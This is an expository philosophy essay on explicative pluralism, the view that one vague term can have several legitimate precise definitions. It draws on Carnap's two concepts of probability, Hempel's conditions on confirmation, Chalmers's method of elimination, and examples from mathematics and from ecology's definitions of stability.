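# Explicative pluralism: offering several precise definitions for one vague term

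## Carnap's method of explication and the two meanings of "probability"

Explication means replacing a vague concept, for some purpose, with a more precise one. Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher of logic and science, gave the method its standard description in the 1940s and in 1950. The vague concept is called the explicandum (plural explicanda), and the precise concept proposed to replace it is called the explicatum (plural explicata). The 2006 definition of "planet" is an example. The word had no binding definition until then, and the discovery of new objects orbiting the Sun had left astronomers unsure which to count as planets. The International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto lost its status as a planet, and the other eight kept theirs. The Internet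 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* article describes this as a simple and largely unproblematic explication.

The astronomers settled on one definition for everybody, but philosophers disagree about whether explication should always end that way. Monists hold that one definition of a term should eventually prevail. Explicative pluralists hold that several explicata for one vague term can be legitimate at the same time. Carnap's writings supply the vocabulary for this disagreement, and his treatment of "probability" is its best-known example, though people often retell it wrongly.

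### Clarifying the explicandum

Carnap presented explication in a 1945 paper, "The Two Concepts of Probability", and more fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He meant the rest of the book as a worked example of the method (De Benedetto 2023). The first chapter is also available separately in Czech translation as *O explikaci* (1968).

Carnap held that even though the explicandum is vague, people must make it as clear as they can which concept they mean before they define it, or the whole discussion may be wasted. Full precision is out of reach at this stage, so he asked only for practical clarity. A term as X uses it is clear in this sense to Y if Y can correctly predict how X will interpret it in most simple, ordinary cases. Examples, counterexamples and loose paraphrases usually suffice. Someone who wants to explicate "salt" can explain that she means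 the stuff in the kitchen and not the large class of compounds that chemists call salts. Someone who wants to explicate "true" can set aside "a true friend" and "a true democracy" and keep the sense in which a report is true. These remarks only state the problem. The explication of "salt" is "sodium chloride", and that of "true" is a formal definition such as the one the logician Alfred Tarski gave.

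Carnap complained that philosophers very often skip this step. They ask what causality, life, or justice is, and start answering without first checking that the word is clear enough for the purpose.

### Fish, piscis and the four requirements

Carnap argues that once the explicandum is clear, the best explicatum need not be the concept closest to it, because scientists often have good reasons to choose a less similar one. In older usage, "fish" meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists kept the word but replaced the concept with a narrower one, which covers cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills. Carnap calls the zoologists' concept "piscis" to distinguish it from the older one.

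According to Carnap, nobody refuted the old opinion that whales are fish, which was correct in the older sense of "fish". Zoologists changed a rule of language because they had found that animals living in water share few other properties, whereas a great many general statements hold of cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. The facts did not force this choice, since zoologists could have adopted another concept, just as exact as piscis and much closer to ordinary usage, that included whales and seals.

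From cases like this Carnap arrives at four requirements on an explicatum:

1. Similarity to the explicandum. In most cases where people have so far used the explicandum, they can use the explicatum. Carnap does not ask for close similarity and permits considerable differences.
2. Exactness. Explicit rules, for instance a definition, govern the use of the explicatum and tie it into a well-connected system of scientific concepts.
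3. Fruitfulness. The explicatum helps people to formulate many general statements: empirical laws or, for a logical concept, theorems.
4. Simplicity. The definition, and the laws that use the concept, are as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Each is a matter of degree. Simplicity ranks last and mostly serves to break ties between concepts that seem equally fruitful.

Carnap's criteria are less precise than they look, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article collects several objections to them. Carnap never settled in what respect an explicatum must be similar to its explicandum. Some readers think he wanted the two to apply to mostly the same things, while the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked only that a system of explicata mirror the relations among the explicanda. For exactness, Carnap sympathised with the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess's idea that one expression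 is more precise than another if its admissible interpretations are some, but not all, of the other's. Fruitfulness is hard to measure by counting general statements, because trivial rewording can multiply any of them without end. On the Lund philosopher Erik Olsson's reading, in *Explicationist Epistemology and Epistemic Pluralism* (2017), the criteria also leave no room for ethical and legal concepts, because fruitfulness covers only empirical laws and logical theorems. He proposes broadening the fruitfulness criterion, which seems right to me, though it makes "fruitful" depend even more on what a person is trying to do.

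### Better or worse, but not correct

Carnap contrasts explication with problems such as "What is 3 times 5?" or what happens when an electric current passes through water. In those problems, as is usual in science, both the question and the answer are stated in exact terms, and there is a right answer. In explication the term to be explicated, the explicandum, is inexact; if it were exact, no explication would be needed. There is therefore no clear fact about whether its exact replacement, the explicatum, matches it. Carnap concludes that it makes no good sense to ask whether an explicatum is right or wrong, but that one can ask whether it is satisfactory, whether it is more satisfactory than a rival, and to what degree.

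This does not make all proposals equally good. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, found no laws that connected it to anything else, and eventually dropped it as unfruitful. Facts can give reason to reject an explicatum, but they cannot show that any one explicatum is the only right one. The requirements do not help much with this either, because they can conflict. Apart from putting simplicity last, as Olsson observes, Carnap gives no rule for weighing them, so it is just as rational to favour fruitfulness over similarity as the reverse.

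Nearly everyone weighs Carnap's criteria the same way in the case of temperature. One could define temperature so that two bodies have the same temperature whenever human skin detects no difference between them. That concept would be closer to the everyday one than the concept based on thermometers, but it would be harder to measure and would make the laws more complicated, and physicists have no use for it. Few people object to replacing the everyday concept here, though Carnap's critic P. F. Strawson thought that replacing a concept in this way merely changes the subject.

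### Rain tomorrow and a die that shows an ace

Carnap claims that the word "probability" has two main explicanda. Probability1 is the degree to which a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis, which is a logical relation between the two. Probability2 is the long-run relative frequency of one property among the things or events that have another.

Carnap gives the example of a forecast that, on the given meteorological observations, the probability of rain tomorrow is one-fifth. He reads this as a statement of probability1, in which one-fifth describes the relation between a report of observations and a prediction, not the rain itself. One can establish the statement by calculation from the report, the prediction and a set of inductive rules that fix how strongly the report supports the prediction. Whether it rains does not affect the statement's truth, and fresh readings in the evening would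 support a new statement about new evidence without changing the old one. More exactly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* supplement on Carnap, where the rules of a language determine a single measure of confirmation, a statement that gives the probability of a hypothesis on some evidence is true or false by those rules alone.

His other example is the statement that a die shows an ace, the face with one spot, one time in six. This is a statement of probability2, and it describes the world. If the die is loaded, the statement is false, and calculating from the rules of a language would not reveal that. Someone has to throw the die many times and count the aces. The count is never conclusive, because the long run extends beyond any series of throws a person can complete. If 6,000 throws gave about 1,000 aces, how strongly that result supported the figure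 of one-sixth would be a question about probability1.

Probability1 relates statements, so it can apply to a single event, such as rain on one particular day. Probability2 relates kinds, such as throws of this die and throws that land on the ace, and does not depend on anyone's evidence. The two concepts are easy to confuse because they obey the same mathematical axioms and often take the same value. For example, if a person's only relevant knowledge is that the die shows an ace one time in six, the degree to which that knowledge supports an ace on the next throw is also one-sixth. More generally, Carnap treated probability1 as an estimate of probability2.

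John Maynard Keynes and others had defended a logical conception of probability, and Richard von Mises and others a frequency conception, as though only one could be right. Carnap thought the dispute futile because the two camps were describing different concepts, both of which science needs. Hans Reichenbach, who favored the frequency conception, held instead that the two concepts are fundamentally the same. David Lewis (1980) praised Carnap for separating two concepts, but would have distinguished a person's degree of belief from objective chance instead.

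### Two explicanda, many explicata

In the 1945 paper, Carnap separates two explicanda that share the word "probability", rather than two explicata of one vague concept, and he takes it as obvious that there are many explicata. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap correctly treats probability1 and probability2 as different explicanda. The separation therefore belongs to the clarifying step, as does the remark about kitchen salt. Carnap later split "confirms" in a similar way.

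Probability1 alone has many possible explicata, as a small example shows. Suppose a language has one property, B, and names for four objects, a, b, c and d. Each object either has B or lacks it, which gives sixteen possible cases. Carnap requires a measure of confirmation to obey the axioms of probability, to give every case a positive probability, and to give equal probability to cases that differ only in which objects have B. The sixteen cases thus fall into five groups, by the number of objects that have B, from none to four.

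Many measures pass these tests. An "equal cases" measure gives each of the sixteen cases 1/16. An "equal groups" measure gives each of the five groups 1/5 and divides it evenly among the cases in the group. Now let the evidence be that a, b and c have B, and ask how strongly it supports the hypothesis that d has B too. Only two cases fit the evidence: all four objects have B, or all but d do. Under equal cases the answer is

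(1/16) ÷ (1/16 + 1/16) = 1/2.

Under equal groups the case with four Bs has probability 1/5, and the case in which only d lacks B has a quarter of 1/5, or 1/20, so the answer is

(1/5) ÷ (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5.

Both measures are exact and address the same vague question about support, but they differ on whether three successes give any reason to expect a fourth. If all cases are weighted equally, the successes give none, which departs sharply from what people mean by evidence. In 1950 Carnap still hoped to single out one measure, and he defined one in an appendix to the book, but his later work dealt with ever larger classes of measures.

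### Several meanings, or several versions of one meaning

More generally, Olsson says that one word may stand for several explicanda, and one explicandum may have several reasonable explicata. His example of a word with several explicanda is "knowledge". A dictionary lists, among other senses, the understanding of a subject, the sum of what is known, awareness gained by experience, and information held on a computer system. Each sense could be explicated separately. The sum of what is known suggests an account on which knowledge is simply true belief, while the understanding of a subject suggests an account of how a person's beliefs fit together.

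A monist can accept all of that, because definitions of different explicanda do not compete. Nobody thinks that a single definition of "bank" must cover both rivers and money. The serious disagreement is about several explicata for one explicandum. These do compete, so anyone who keeps more than one has to explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap's conception of explication allows this, since one concept can have different explications for different purposes. Carnap's own chapter contains only a mild example. He counts two scientific concepts for the everyday "warmer", a comparative one defined by a thermometer and the numerical concept of temperature. But he adds that only temperature matters to science and that the comparative concept is a handy abbreviation for "having a higher temperature".

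Olsson's case is stronger. In it, the explicandum is knowledge as the understanding of a subject, and one wants to say what it is for a person's beliefs to cohere. In 1985 the philosopher Laurence BonJour gave five conditions. A coherent system of beliefs must be logically consistent. Its coherence increases with its probabilistic consistency and with the number and strength of its inferential connections, and decreases as it breaks into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. BonJour says little about how the conditions combine, so if one system has more connections and another has fewer anomalies, he offers no way to tell which coheres better.

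Paul Thagard, a philosopher who works with computer models, offered seven principles instead. A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and the more hypotheses an explanation needs, the less they cohere. Observation statements have some acceptability of their own. Contradictory statements are incoherent with each other, and so are rival explanations that have no explanatory link. Thagard turned the principles into code, so a computer can calculate which of two systems is more coherent on a specific issue.

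BonJour wanted to understand the human epistemic condition, and in particular whether a person can defend all of their beliefs at once against a sceptic. A rough account was enough for that. Thagard wanted verdicts on particular cases. Olsson therefore reconstructs the two accounts as explicata of the same explicandum that weight Carnap's requirements differently and differ most visibly in exactness. A critic could reply that BonJour and Thagard had different explicanda, since BonJour measures a whole system of beliefs, whereas Thagard begins with relations between pairs of propositions and gives observation a special standing that is absent from BonJour's five conditions.

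Another of Olsson's examples is harder to explain away like that, because the starting idea is plainly shared. Reliabilists hold that knowledge is true belief acquired by a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. "Tends to" still needs a precise reading. One reading counts the beliefs that the process actually produces, past, present and future. Another also counts those it would have produced in similar possible situations. Peter Baumann prefers a probabilistic reading to one based on possible worlds, partly because probabilities capture more than a ranking of worlds by closeness and partly because natural scientists already use them. Olsson thinks the choice depends on the purpose of the investigation.

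## Deciding whether a term needs more than one definition

Some vague terms need several precise definitions, some need only one, and some cause so much confusion that people would do better without them. When several definitions seem right, the term may have separate meanings, as "bank" does, or one meaning that people can make precise in more than one way, as "tends to" does in a reliabilist's account of knowledge.

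Two tests help tell these cases apart. The conflict test is to list everything a good definition of the term should make true and check whether it can all be true at once. The elimination test is to stop using the term and check whether anyone still disagrees. The conflict test is worth running first because it doesn't require an opponent and often suggests which distinction to try in the elimination test.

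### Hempel's conditions on "confirms"

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, collected requirements of this kind for "confirms", the relation between evidence and a hypothesis that the evidence supports. Slightly simplified, he accepted three:

- Entailment condition: evidence confirms whatever follows logically from it. The observation that an object is black confirms that it is black or grey.
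- Consequence condition: evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever follows from that hypothesis.
- Consistency condition: unless the evidence contradicts itself, it does not confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other.

He then considered a fourth, the converse consequence condition. Under this condition, evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis that entails it. Scientists often seem to reason this way, as when they take the experiments that confirm Galileo's law of falling bodies to confirm Newton's law of gravitation as well.

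If this fourth condition is added to the others, any observation confirms any hypothesis, which is absurd. Suppose the evidence is that a certain object is a raven. By the entailment condition, it confirms "this is a raven". By the converse consequence condition, it confirms the stronger statement "this is a raven, and Hooke's law holds". By the consequence condition, it confirms Hooke's law, the law that a spring stretches in proportion to the load on it. The same steps work for any other observation and hypothesis.

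Hempel gave "confirms" a single definition rather than concluding that it has two meanings. He rejected the converse consequence condition and argued that the case of Galileo and Newton is special, because Galileo's law is roughly Newton's law applied to the Earth and an object near its surface. His definition satisfies his three conditions. Its basic idea is that a report confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis holds among the objects the report mentions.

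Hempel was less sure of the consistency condition. A finite set of measurements can fit several curves that contradict one another at points that were not measured, and one might want to say that the measurements confirm all of them. He kept the condition partly because it limits how strong a hypothesis the evidence can confirm.

### One red card

Carnap thought that Hempel had conflated two concepts of confirmation. On the first, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if Pr(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some fixed value, such as 0.95. On the second, E confirms H if E raises the probability of H, so that Pr(H | E) is greater than Pr(H). Carnap set out the distinction in the preface to the 1962 edition of his book on probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also admitted there that parts of the first edition had failed to distinguish the two.

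A pack of 52 cards shows the difference. Someone draws one card and tells you only that it is red. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/26. "It is the ace of hearts" entails "it is an ace", but the probability of an ace stays at 1/13 (4/52 before, 2/26 after), because each red ace has become twice as probable and the black aces have become impossible. So evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis without raising the probability of what the hypothesis entails, and the consequence condition fails for raised probability.

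The consequence condition can fail more severely. "It is the ace of hearts" also entails "it is the ace of hearts or a black card". Learning that the card is red lowers the probability of the second statement from 27/52 to 1/26. Anyone who defined confirmation as raised probability and also accepted the consequence condition would have to say that the news confirmed the second statement.

The consequence condition does hold for high probability, because a statement is never less probable than another statement that entails it. But on this concept, evidence can confirm a statement while making it less likely. Learning that the card is red lowers the probability that it is not the ace of hearts from 51/52 (about 0.98) to 25/26 (about 0.96). That is still above 0.95, so the news confirms "it is not the ace of hearts" on the high-probability concept, but counts against it on the raised-probability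 concept.

The conditions fare as follows, with a threshold of at least 1/2 for high probability:

| Condition | High probability | Raised probability |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Holds | Holds, unless the hypothesis was already certain |
| Consequence | Holds | Fails: "ace of hearts" rises, "an ace" does not |
| Consistency | Holds | Fails: "ace of hearts" and "ace of diamonds" both rise |
| Converse consequence | Fails: "not a club" becomes certain, but "a spade", which entails it, becomes impossible | Fails, by the same example |

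Hempel's original consistency condition was stronger, since it required the evidence to be compatible with all the hypotheses it confirms taken together. High probability fails that version. Given that the card is red, the statement "it is not this card" has a probability of 25/26 for each of the 26 red cards, but the 26 statements together rule out every red card. Both concepts also fail a condition in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, under which evidence that confirms each of two hypotheses confirms their conjunction.

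The distinction shows where the raven argument goes wrong, since each step holds under one of the two concepts but neither concept makes every step hold. If confirming a statement means raising its probability, seeing a raven does confirm "this is a raven, and Hooke's law holds", because it removes one way the statement could have been false. But it doesn't change the probability of Hooke's law, so the last step fails. If confirming a statement means that it is highly probable given the evidence, the last step is sound, but the step before it fails, because "this is a raven, and Hooke's law holds" is then exactly as probable as Hooke's law was before. If Hooke's law was already very probable, the evidence does "confirm" it in this sense, but that means only that the law is still probable.

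The converse consequence condition, however, fails for both of Carnap's concepts, so one has to reject it, as Hempel did, even after distinguishing them. Franz Huber (2007), in *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation*, gives a shorter argument that the condition leads to the same absurdity. Any evidence E entails "E or H", whatever H may be, so E confirms "E or H". H also entails "E or H", so by the converse consequence condition E confirms H.

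### What a conflict does not settle

A conflict among plausible requirements has at least two possible explanations. The term may have two meanings, or one of the requirements may be false. The case for two meanings is strong when each disputed requirement always holds for one clear concept and fails for another, as the consequence condition does. It is weaker when a requirement fails on every reading anyone can suggest.

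Even when a conflict comes from two concepts, it may not be obvious which two. Carnap thought Hempel was thinking of raised probability for the entailment condition but slipped into thinking of high probability for the consequence and consistency conditions. Huber finds this uncharitable, since high probability also satisfies the entailment condition, so Hempel could have had one concept in mind for all three. Carnap's reading also doesn't explain what Hempel was thinking of when he considered the converse consequence condition.

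Huber suggests that the two concepts were plausibility and informativeness. Because a weaker hypothesis excludes fewer possibilities than a stronger one, it is at least as plausible and at most as informative. So if a hypothesis is plausible, everything it entails is plausible too (the consequence condition), and if it is informative, any stronger hypothesis is informative too (the converse consequence condition). On this account, Hempel wanted both concepts, saw that they conflicted, and gave up informativeness.

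Huber's account fits the order of Hempel's argument better than Carnap's, and it identifies a concept behind every condition. Carnap's distinction is still more useful for the card, because people confuse "this is now likely" with "this is now more likely".

Huber also shows that a conflict can be resolved with one definition. Roughly, he calls a hypothesis acceptable on the evidence if it is at least as plausible and at least as informative as its negation, and does better on one of the two. In one version of the proposal, a hypothesis is more informative the less probable it was before the evidence came in. Suppose the evidence is that a card drawn from a pack is red. "It is not the ace of hearts" is very plausible but not acceptable, because it rules out only one card. "It is a red card other than the ace of hearts" is acceptable, because it is just as plausible on this evidence and rules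 out 27 cards. Whether the single definition is an improvement depends on whether anyone needs to know the plausibility and the informativeness separately.

The opposite mistake is to assume that if the requirements on a term do not conflict, one definition is enough. Carnap's requirements on a measure of confirmation do not conflict, yet they allow both the "equal cases" and the "equal groups" measures, which give different results.

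The threshold for high probability is similarly open to choice. A probability of 25/26 is high if the threshold is 0.95 but not if it is 0.99, yet someone who prefers 0.99 means the same thing by "probable" as someone who prefers 0.95. The two thresholds give precise versions of one meaning, as do the rival numerical measures of how much a piece of evidence raises a probability. Moritz Cordes (2017), in *The constituents of an explication*, credits the philosopher James Justus with the point that alternative explications can be advisable even when the term is not ambiguous.

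With "true", the conflict seems to come from the concept itself. Plausible requirements on it lead to contradiction in sentences such as "this sentence is not true", and the philosopher Kevin Scharp has proposed two concepts to replace it.

### Banning the word

The conflict test says little about whether a distinction matters to anything people actually disagree about. For that, the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), proposes what he calls the method of elimination. Two people disagree about some sentence, and one suspects that they disagree only because they use one of its words differently. The method goes like this:

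1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two people still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one. As a rough guide, if they came to agree on the new sentence, either way, reasonable people would then agree on the old one too.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If there is none, it was probably just about the word.

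In William James's simple example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to one side, behind it and on the other side. If nobody may use the phrase "go round", no disagreement remains.

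For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers recommends a variant he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They stop saying "freedom" and call the two abilities freedom1 and freedom2. If they then disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom2, they have found a real disagreement. If they agree that freedom1 brings a modest kind of responsibility, that freedom2 would bring a stronger kind, and so on, they were probably disagreeing only about a word.

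The gambit ends the dispute about the card. If "confirms1" stands for high probability and "confirms2" for raised probability, everyone agrees that the news confirms1 "it is not the ace of hearts" but does not confirm2 it, because they agree on the two fractions. People may still disagree about which relation matters when a scientist decides whether an experiment was worth running, but they can have that argument without confusion. Someone choosing between experiments plausibly needs confirms2, and someone about to bet on the card needs confirms1.

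Chalmers advises people to ask which roles they want X to play, and then what can play them, instead of asking what X is. If confirms1 and confirms2 play different roles, "confirms" had separate meanings, and each needs a definition. Subscripted terms that play the same role, such as "probable" at different thresholds, are versions of one meaning.

Chalmers also says that one definition is enough if a community uniformly associates the term with one role, if one role matters far more than the others, or if one property plays all of the roles better than its rivals. He suspects that such cases are rare in philosophy and thinks that people should expect several interesting concepts near most philosophical terms. The test does not establish this, and the expectation applies less obviously to the terms of a mature science.

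### Where elimination misleads

The most serious failure occurs when the banned word is too basic. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may agree on every non-moral fact about an act and disagree about whether it is right. If "right" is banned, they will argue about what people "ought" to do. If "ought" and every other moral word are banned too, they can no longer state their disagreement, though they still have one.

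Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and calls the words that produce it bedrock expressions. His other candidates are "conscious" and "exist". He thinks such words are rare, since nobody could plausibly claim that "car" is one.

The method does not identify these words. When two people find nothing left to disagree about, they have to decide by other means whether their dispute was verbal or they ran out of words to state it, and people with different theories will decide differently. Chalmers thinks two people could agree on everything about how a mouse functions and still genuinely disagree about whether it is conscious. Daniel Dennett thinks no real question would remain. They could both apply the method correctly to "conscious" and reach opposite conclusions about whether the word needs more than one definition.

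The result also depends on who is arguing. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson really disagree about free will, because they disagree about moral responsibility, whereas J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about responsibility and differ only over the words "free will". One verbal dispute shows that two people use a term differently, but one would have to find the same split among many users to show that the term needs two definitions.

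Two people can also agree only verbally, accepting the same sentence but meaning different things by it. Nobody would think to apply the method to them, since they are not arguing. Chalmers recommends trying it on a single person's claims too, which at least makes the speaker explain what purpose the word served.

### When to drop the word

Sometimes the subscripted terms let people say everything they need to under the ban, and the original word would only make it easier to slip from one meaning to another. They then have good reason not to reinstate it. Chalmers gives a likely example from epistemology. Some philosophers say that a belief is justified if it rests on evidence available to the believer, and others say that it is justified if it was produced by a method that tends to lead to truth. Some of them may agree about everything except which of these properties should be called justification.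 Chalmers reads William Alston's book *Beyond "Justification"* as a long application of the method to disputes of this kind. Alston concluded that epistemologists should stop looking for a single property called justification and study the various good features of beliefs directly.

A fruitless definition is a reason to abandon that definition, but not necessarily the word. The psychologists in Carnap's example needed to give up only the quantity they had defined. Some words also have consequences that their subscripted replacements would not have. If a law forbids torture, a court has to decide what counts as torture, and a contract or a marriage may likewise depend on what a word means. Chalmers considers the argument about Pluto plainly verbal, but he thinks it still raised a real question about what "planet" ought to mean, given the word's scientific and cultural roles.

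### Several definitions of one concept

A term may have several published definitions and still need only one. The standard example is "computable function". Before the 1930s, mathematicians had only an informal idea of a function whose values a person could work out by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church then defined such functions with a system of symbols called the lambda calculus, Kurt Gödel with systems of equations, and Alan Turing with an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The definitions look very different, but Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that they pick out the same functions of whole numbers. If the subscript gambit were used here, computable1, computable2 and computable3 would therefore all apply to the same functions.

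The equivalence of these three definitions of computability is good evidence that the informal idea was more precise than it looked, but it doesn't show that the definitions are right, since they could all be wrong together. Gödel doubted Church's proposal and was persuaded only by Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating. The equivalence also covers only functions of whole numbers. Models of computation on real numbers are not all equivalent. One well-known model lets a machine test in a single step whether a number is exactly zero. In another, the machine reads the digits one at a time, so it can never confirm that a number is zero, however many zeros it has read.

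Ordered pairs are a different case because their definitions disagree. An ordered pair (a, b) is a pair whose order matters. Mathematicians who want to build everything out of sets need a set to represent it, but the members of a set have no order. Norbert Wiener proposed {{{a}, ∅}, {{b}}}, in which the empty set ∅ marks the first member. Kazimierz Kuratowski proposed {{a}, {a, b}}, in which the first member appears in both inner sets. So {a} is a member of Kuratowski's set, but in general not of Wiener's.

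W. V. Quine thought that this disagreement did not matter. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he required only that a definition of the ordered pair guarantee that if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w. Wiener's and Kuratowski's definitions both do this, and nobody had an opinion about whether {a} belongs to an ordered pair before these definitions existed, so one can use either and ignore the other.

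But whether a difference matters depends on what the definitions are used for. In systems that place each set one level above its members, Kuratowski's pair is two levels above a and b, and Wiener's is three. This difference can matter to logicians who work in such systems, and some of them use another definition that keeps the pair on the same level as a and b.

Dimension is the most instructive of these cases, partly because Carnap took Karl Menger's definition of it as a model explication. Menger's idea was that any point has small regions around it whose boundaries have one dimension fewer than the space. On a line, the boundary of a small interval is two points, which have dimension 0, so the line has dimension 1. A second definition applies the same idea to closed sets instead of single points. A third uses how much small patches must overlap to cover the space. Small patches can cover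 a line with no point in more than two of them, and a plane with no point in more than three, so the dimension is that number minus one.

The three definitions always agree on separable metric spaces, which have a distance between points and a countable set of points that comes as close as one likes to every point. These include the line, the plane, ordinary space and every part of them. Somebody who worked only on these spaces could use whichever definition was easiest. The definitions can disagree on other spaces. In 1962 Prabir Roy described a space with a distance but no such countable set, which has dimension 0 on Menger's definition and dimension 1 on the other two. So "dimension" came to need more than one definition when mathematicians began to study a wider class of spaces, although the definitions themselves had not changed.

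## Arguments for and against keeping several definitions

The definitions of dimension are not interchangeable for spaces like the one Roy described, but mathematicians could still agree on one and drop the others. Monists think every dispute over a definition should eventually end that way. Pluralists usually begin their reply with Carnap's claim that no explicatum is the correct one, but that claim alone gives pluralism little support.

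### No correct explicatum

Carnap based this claim on the vagueness of the explicandum, and pluralists infer from it that several explicata can be legitimate at the same time. The claim also fits his wider view of language. According to Pearson's *Carnap, Explication, and Social History* (2017), Carnap held that everyone is free to build whatever form of language they like, and he distinguished two kinds of question. An internal question arises within a language whose rules determine the answer. For example, "Does the number 5 exist?" has the answer yes in a language that contains the axioms of arithmetic. An external question is about whether to use a language, and people can answer it only on practical grounds. Choosing an explicatum is an external question, because nobody can state the vague explicandum in the exact language of its replacement.

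However, the pluralists' inference fails. Neither the left nor the right is the correct side of the road to drive on, yet every country has to pick one. Carnap's claim refutes monists who say that all definitions but one are false, but not those who say that one definition is more useful than the others or that people do better if they all use the same one.

### Conflicting requirements

Olsson's point that Carnap assigns no weights to his criteria for explication gives pluralists a stronger argument. If one definition is more fruitful and another is closer to ordinary use, people who choose differently between them may be equally rational.

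A monist can reply that there may be good reasons for a particular weighting even if Carnap didn't supply them. Many readers think he did, by ranking fruitfulness above the other requirements. Olsson himself says that context guides the weights to some extent. For instance, an AI programmer may need a very exact definition of knowledge, while a rougher one may be enough elsewhere. But if context fixes the weights, one definition may be best in each context. The argument then supports several definitions of a term only if several contexts continue to coexist.

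Olsson also limits the choice of weights, since he thinks all four requirements must count for something. J. L. Austin, Gilbert Ryle and other philosophers of ordinary language cared only about similarity. At the other extreme, some logicians who study formal systems of "knowledge" don't care whether their concept resembles the ordinary one. Olsson regards both approaches as limiting cases rather than proper explications. A pluralist can therefore reject a proposal for ignoring a requirement, even without a rule for ranking the rest.

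### Two definitions of ecological stability

The best argument for pluralism is that people use a concept for different purposes, and no single definition serves all of them well. *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus 2011) gives a detailed example from ecology. Early ecologists spoke loosely of a "balance of nature", but most now use one of two kinds of exact definition of stability.

Lyapunov stability comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. A community of plants and animals can be described by a list of numbers, such as the biomass (total living weight) of each species. An equilibrium is a state the community would stay in if nothing disturbed it. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if for every positive distance ε, however small, there is a positive distance δ such that a community that starts within δ of the equilibrium always remains within ε of it. Roughly, small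 disturbances have only small effects.

The ecologist David Tilman's "temporal stability" is a number that ecologists can estimate from field records. It is the average total biomass of a community over some period, divided by the standard deviation of that total. For example, a meadow that averaged 100 grams per square metre would have a temporal stability of 10 if the standard deviation were 10, and 4 if it were 25.

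A community can be stable in one of these senses and not in the other. A community at an unstable equilibrium may hardly change during a quiet summer, so its temporal stability is high, although a small disturbance would send it far from that equilibrium. Conversely, a community whose equilibrium is Lyapunov stable may fluctuate a great deal if storms keep hitting it.

The definitions are also fruitful in different ways. Lyapunov's definition of stability lets ecologists apply a well-developed mathematical theory to their models. But Justus points out that ecologists usually lack accurate models of real communities, and that without such a model they would, strictly speaking, have to watch a community indefinitely to establish that it is stable. Tilman's definition avoids this problem, but ecologists can't tell from a record of past fluctuations what a new disturbance would do.

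This argument works only if both purposes persist and no single definition serves both nearly as well as two do. "Computable function" fails the second condition because its equivalent definitions all pick out the same functions. Ecological stability seems to meet both conditions. A critic could say that "balance of nature" always had two meanings, constancy and resistance to disturbance, so ecologists have explicated two concepts once each. Justus treats it as one concept explicated in two ways. It's hard to say who is right, but either way ecologists have reason to keep both definitions, provided the gain is worth the effort of learning them and keeping them apart.

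### Reichenbach's single concept of probability

One way to resist pluralism is to argue that the apparently different concepts are really the same. Hans Reichenbach argued this about probability in 1938, seven years before Carnap's paper on the two concepts of probability. In "Probability and Induction", a chapter of his book *Experience and Prediction*, he called the view that there are two unlike concepts the "disparity conception" and his own view the "identity conception". He conceded that one concept applies to events and the other to propositions, but he thought both could be interpreted as frequencies, the first of events and the second of true propositions about events.

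Reichenbach's main argument is about testing. Suppose one person says that the probability of throwing more than 1 with a die is 5/6, and another says it is 3/4. A single throw can't show who is right, because either result is compatible with both claims. Reichenbach held that a meaningful statement must be testable, so he concluded that a probability statement always concerns a class of similar events, whose outcomes people can count, and never a single event.

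When a probability statement seems to be about a single event, Reichenbach interprets it as a statement about a class of cases. Historians think it highly probable that Napoleon was ill during the battle of Leipzig, and less probable that the foundling Kaspar Hauser was a prince's son. On his account, this is because the first claim comes from a type of chronicle that has usually proved reliable when checked, and the second from a type that often has not.

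Reichenbach then considers the objection that if a doctor says your friend will probably die of tuberculosis, you want to know about your friend, not about other patients. He answers that people want probabilities in order to act. Someone who always expects the more probable outcome will be right most often in the long run, and he thinks this justifies expecting it now. He calls such an expectation a "posit", meaning something a person treats as true without claiming that it is true. Its "weight" is the frequency in the relevant class.

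Carnap replies with a case in which the two numbers agree. Suppose someone has observed 30 things of some kind, and 20 of them had a certain property. On a suitable measure, the probability1 that the next one has it is 2/3 or close to it. (The "equal groups" measure gives 21/32, or about 0.66.) This is also the frequency in the sample, but that frequency is part of the evidence, and the probability1 statement is about how strongly the evidence supports a prediction. It would still be true if the observer had miscounted. It is also not a statement of probability2, the long-run frequency. If the long-run frequency turned out to be 1/2, anyone who had put probability2 at 2/3 would have been wrong, but the probability1 statement would still be true. Carnap compares this to measuring temperature by the volume of some mercury, where the two numbers may coincide although temperature and volume are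 different quantities.

This also answers the argument about testing. As with the rain forecast, observing whether the event occurs does not test a probability1 statement.

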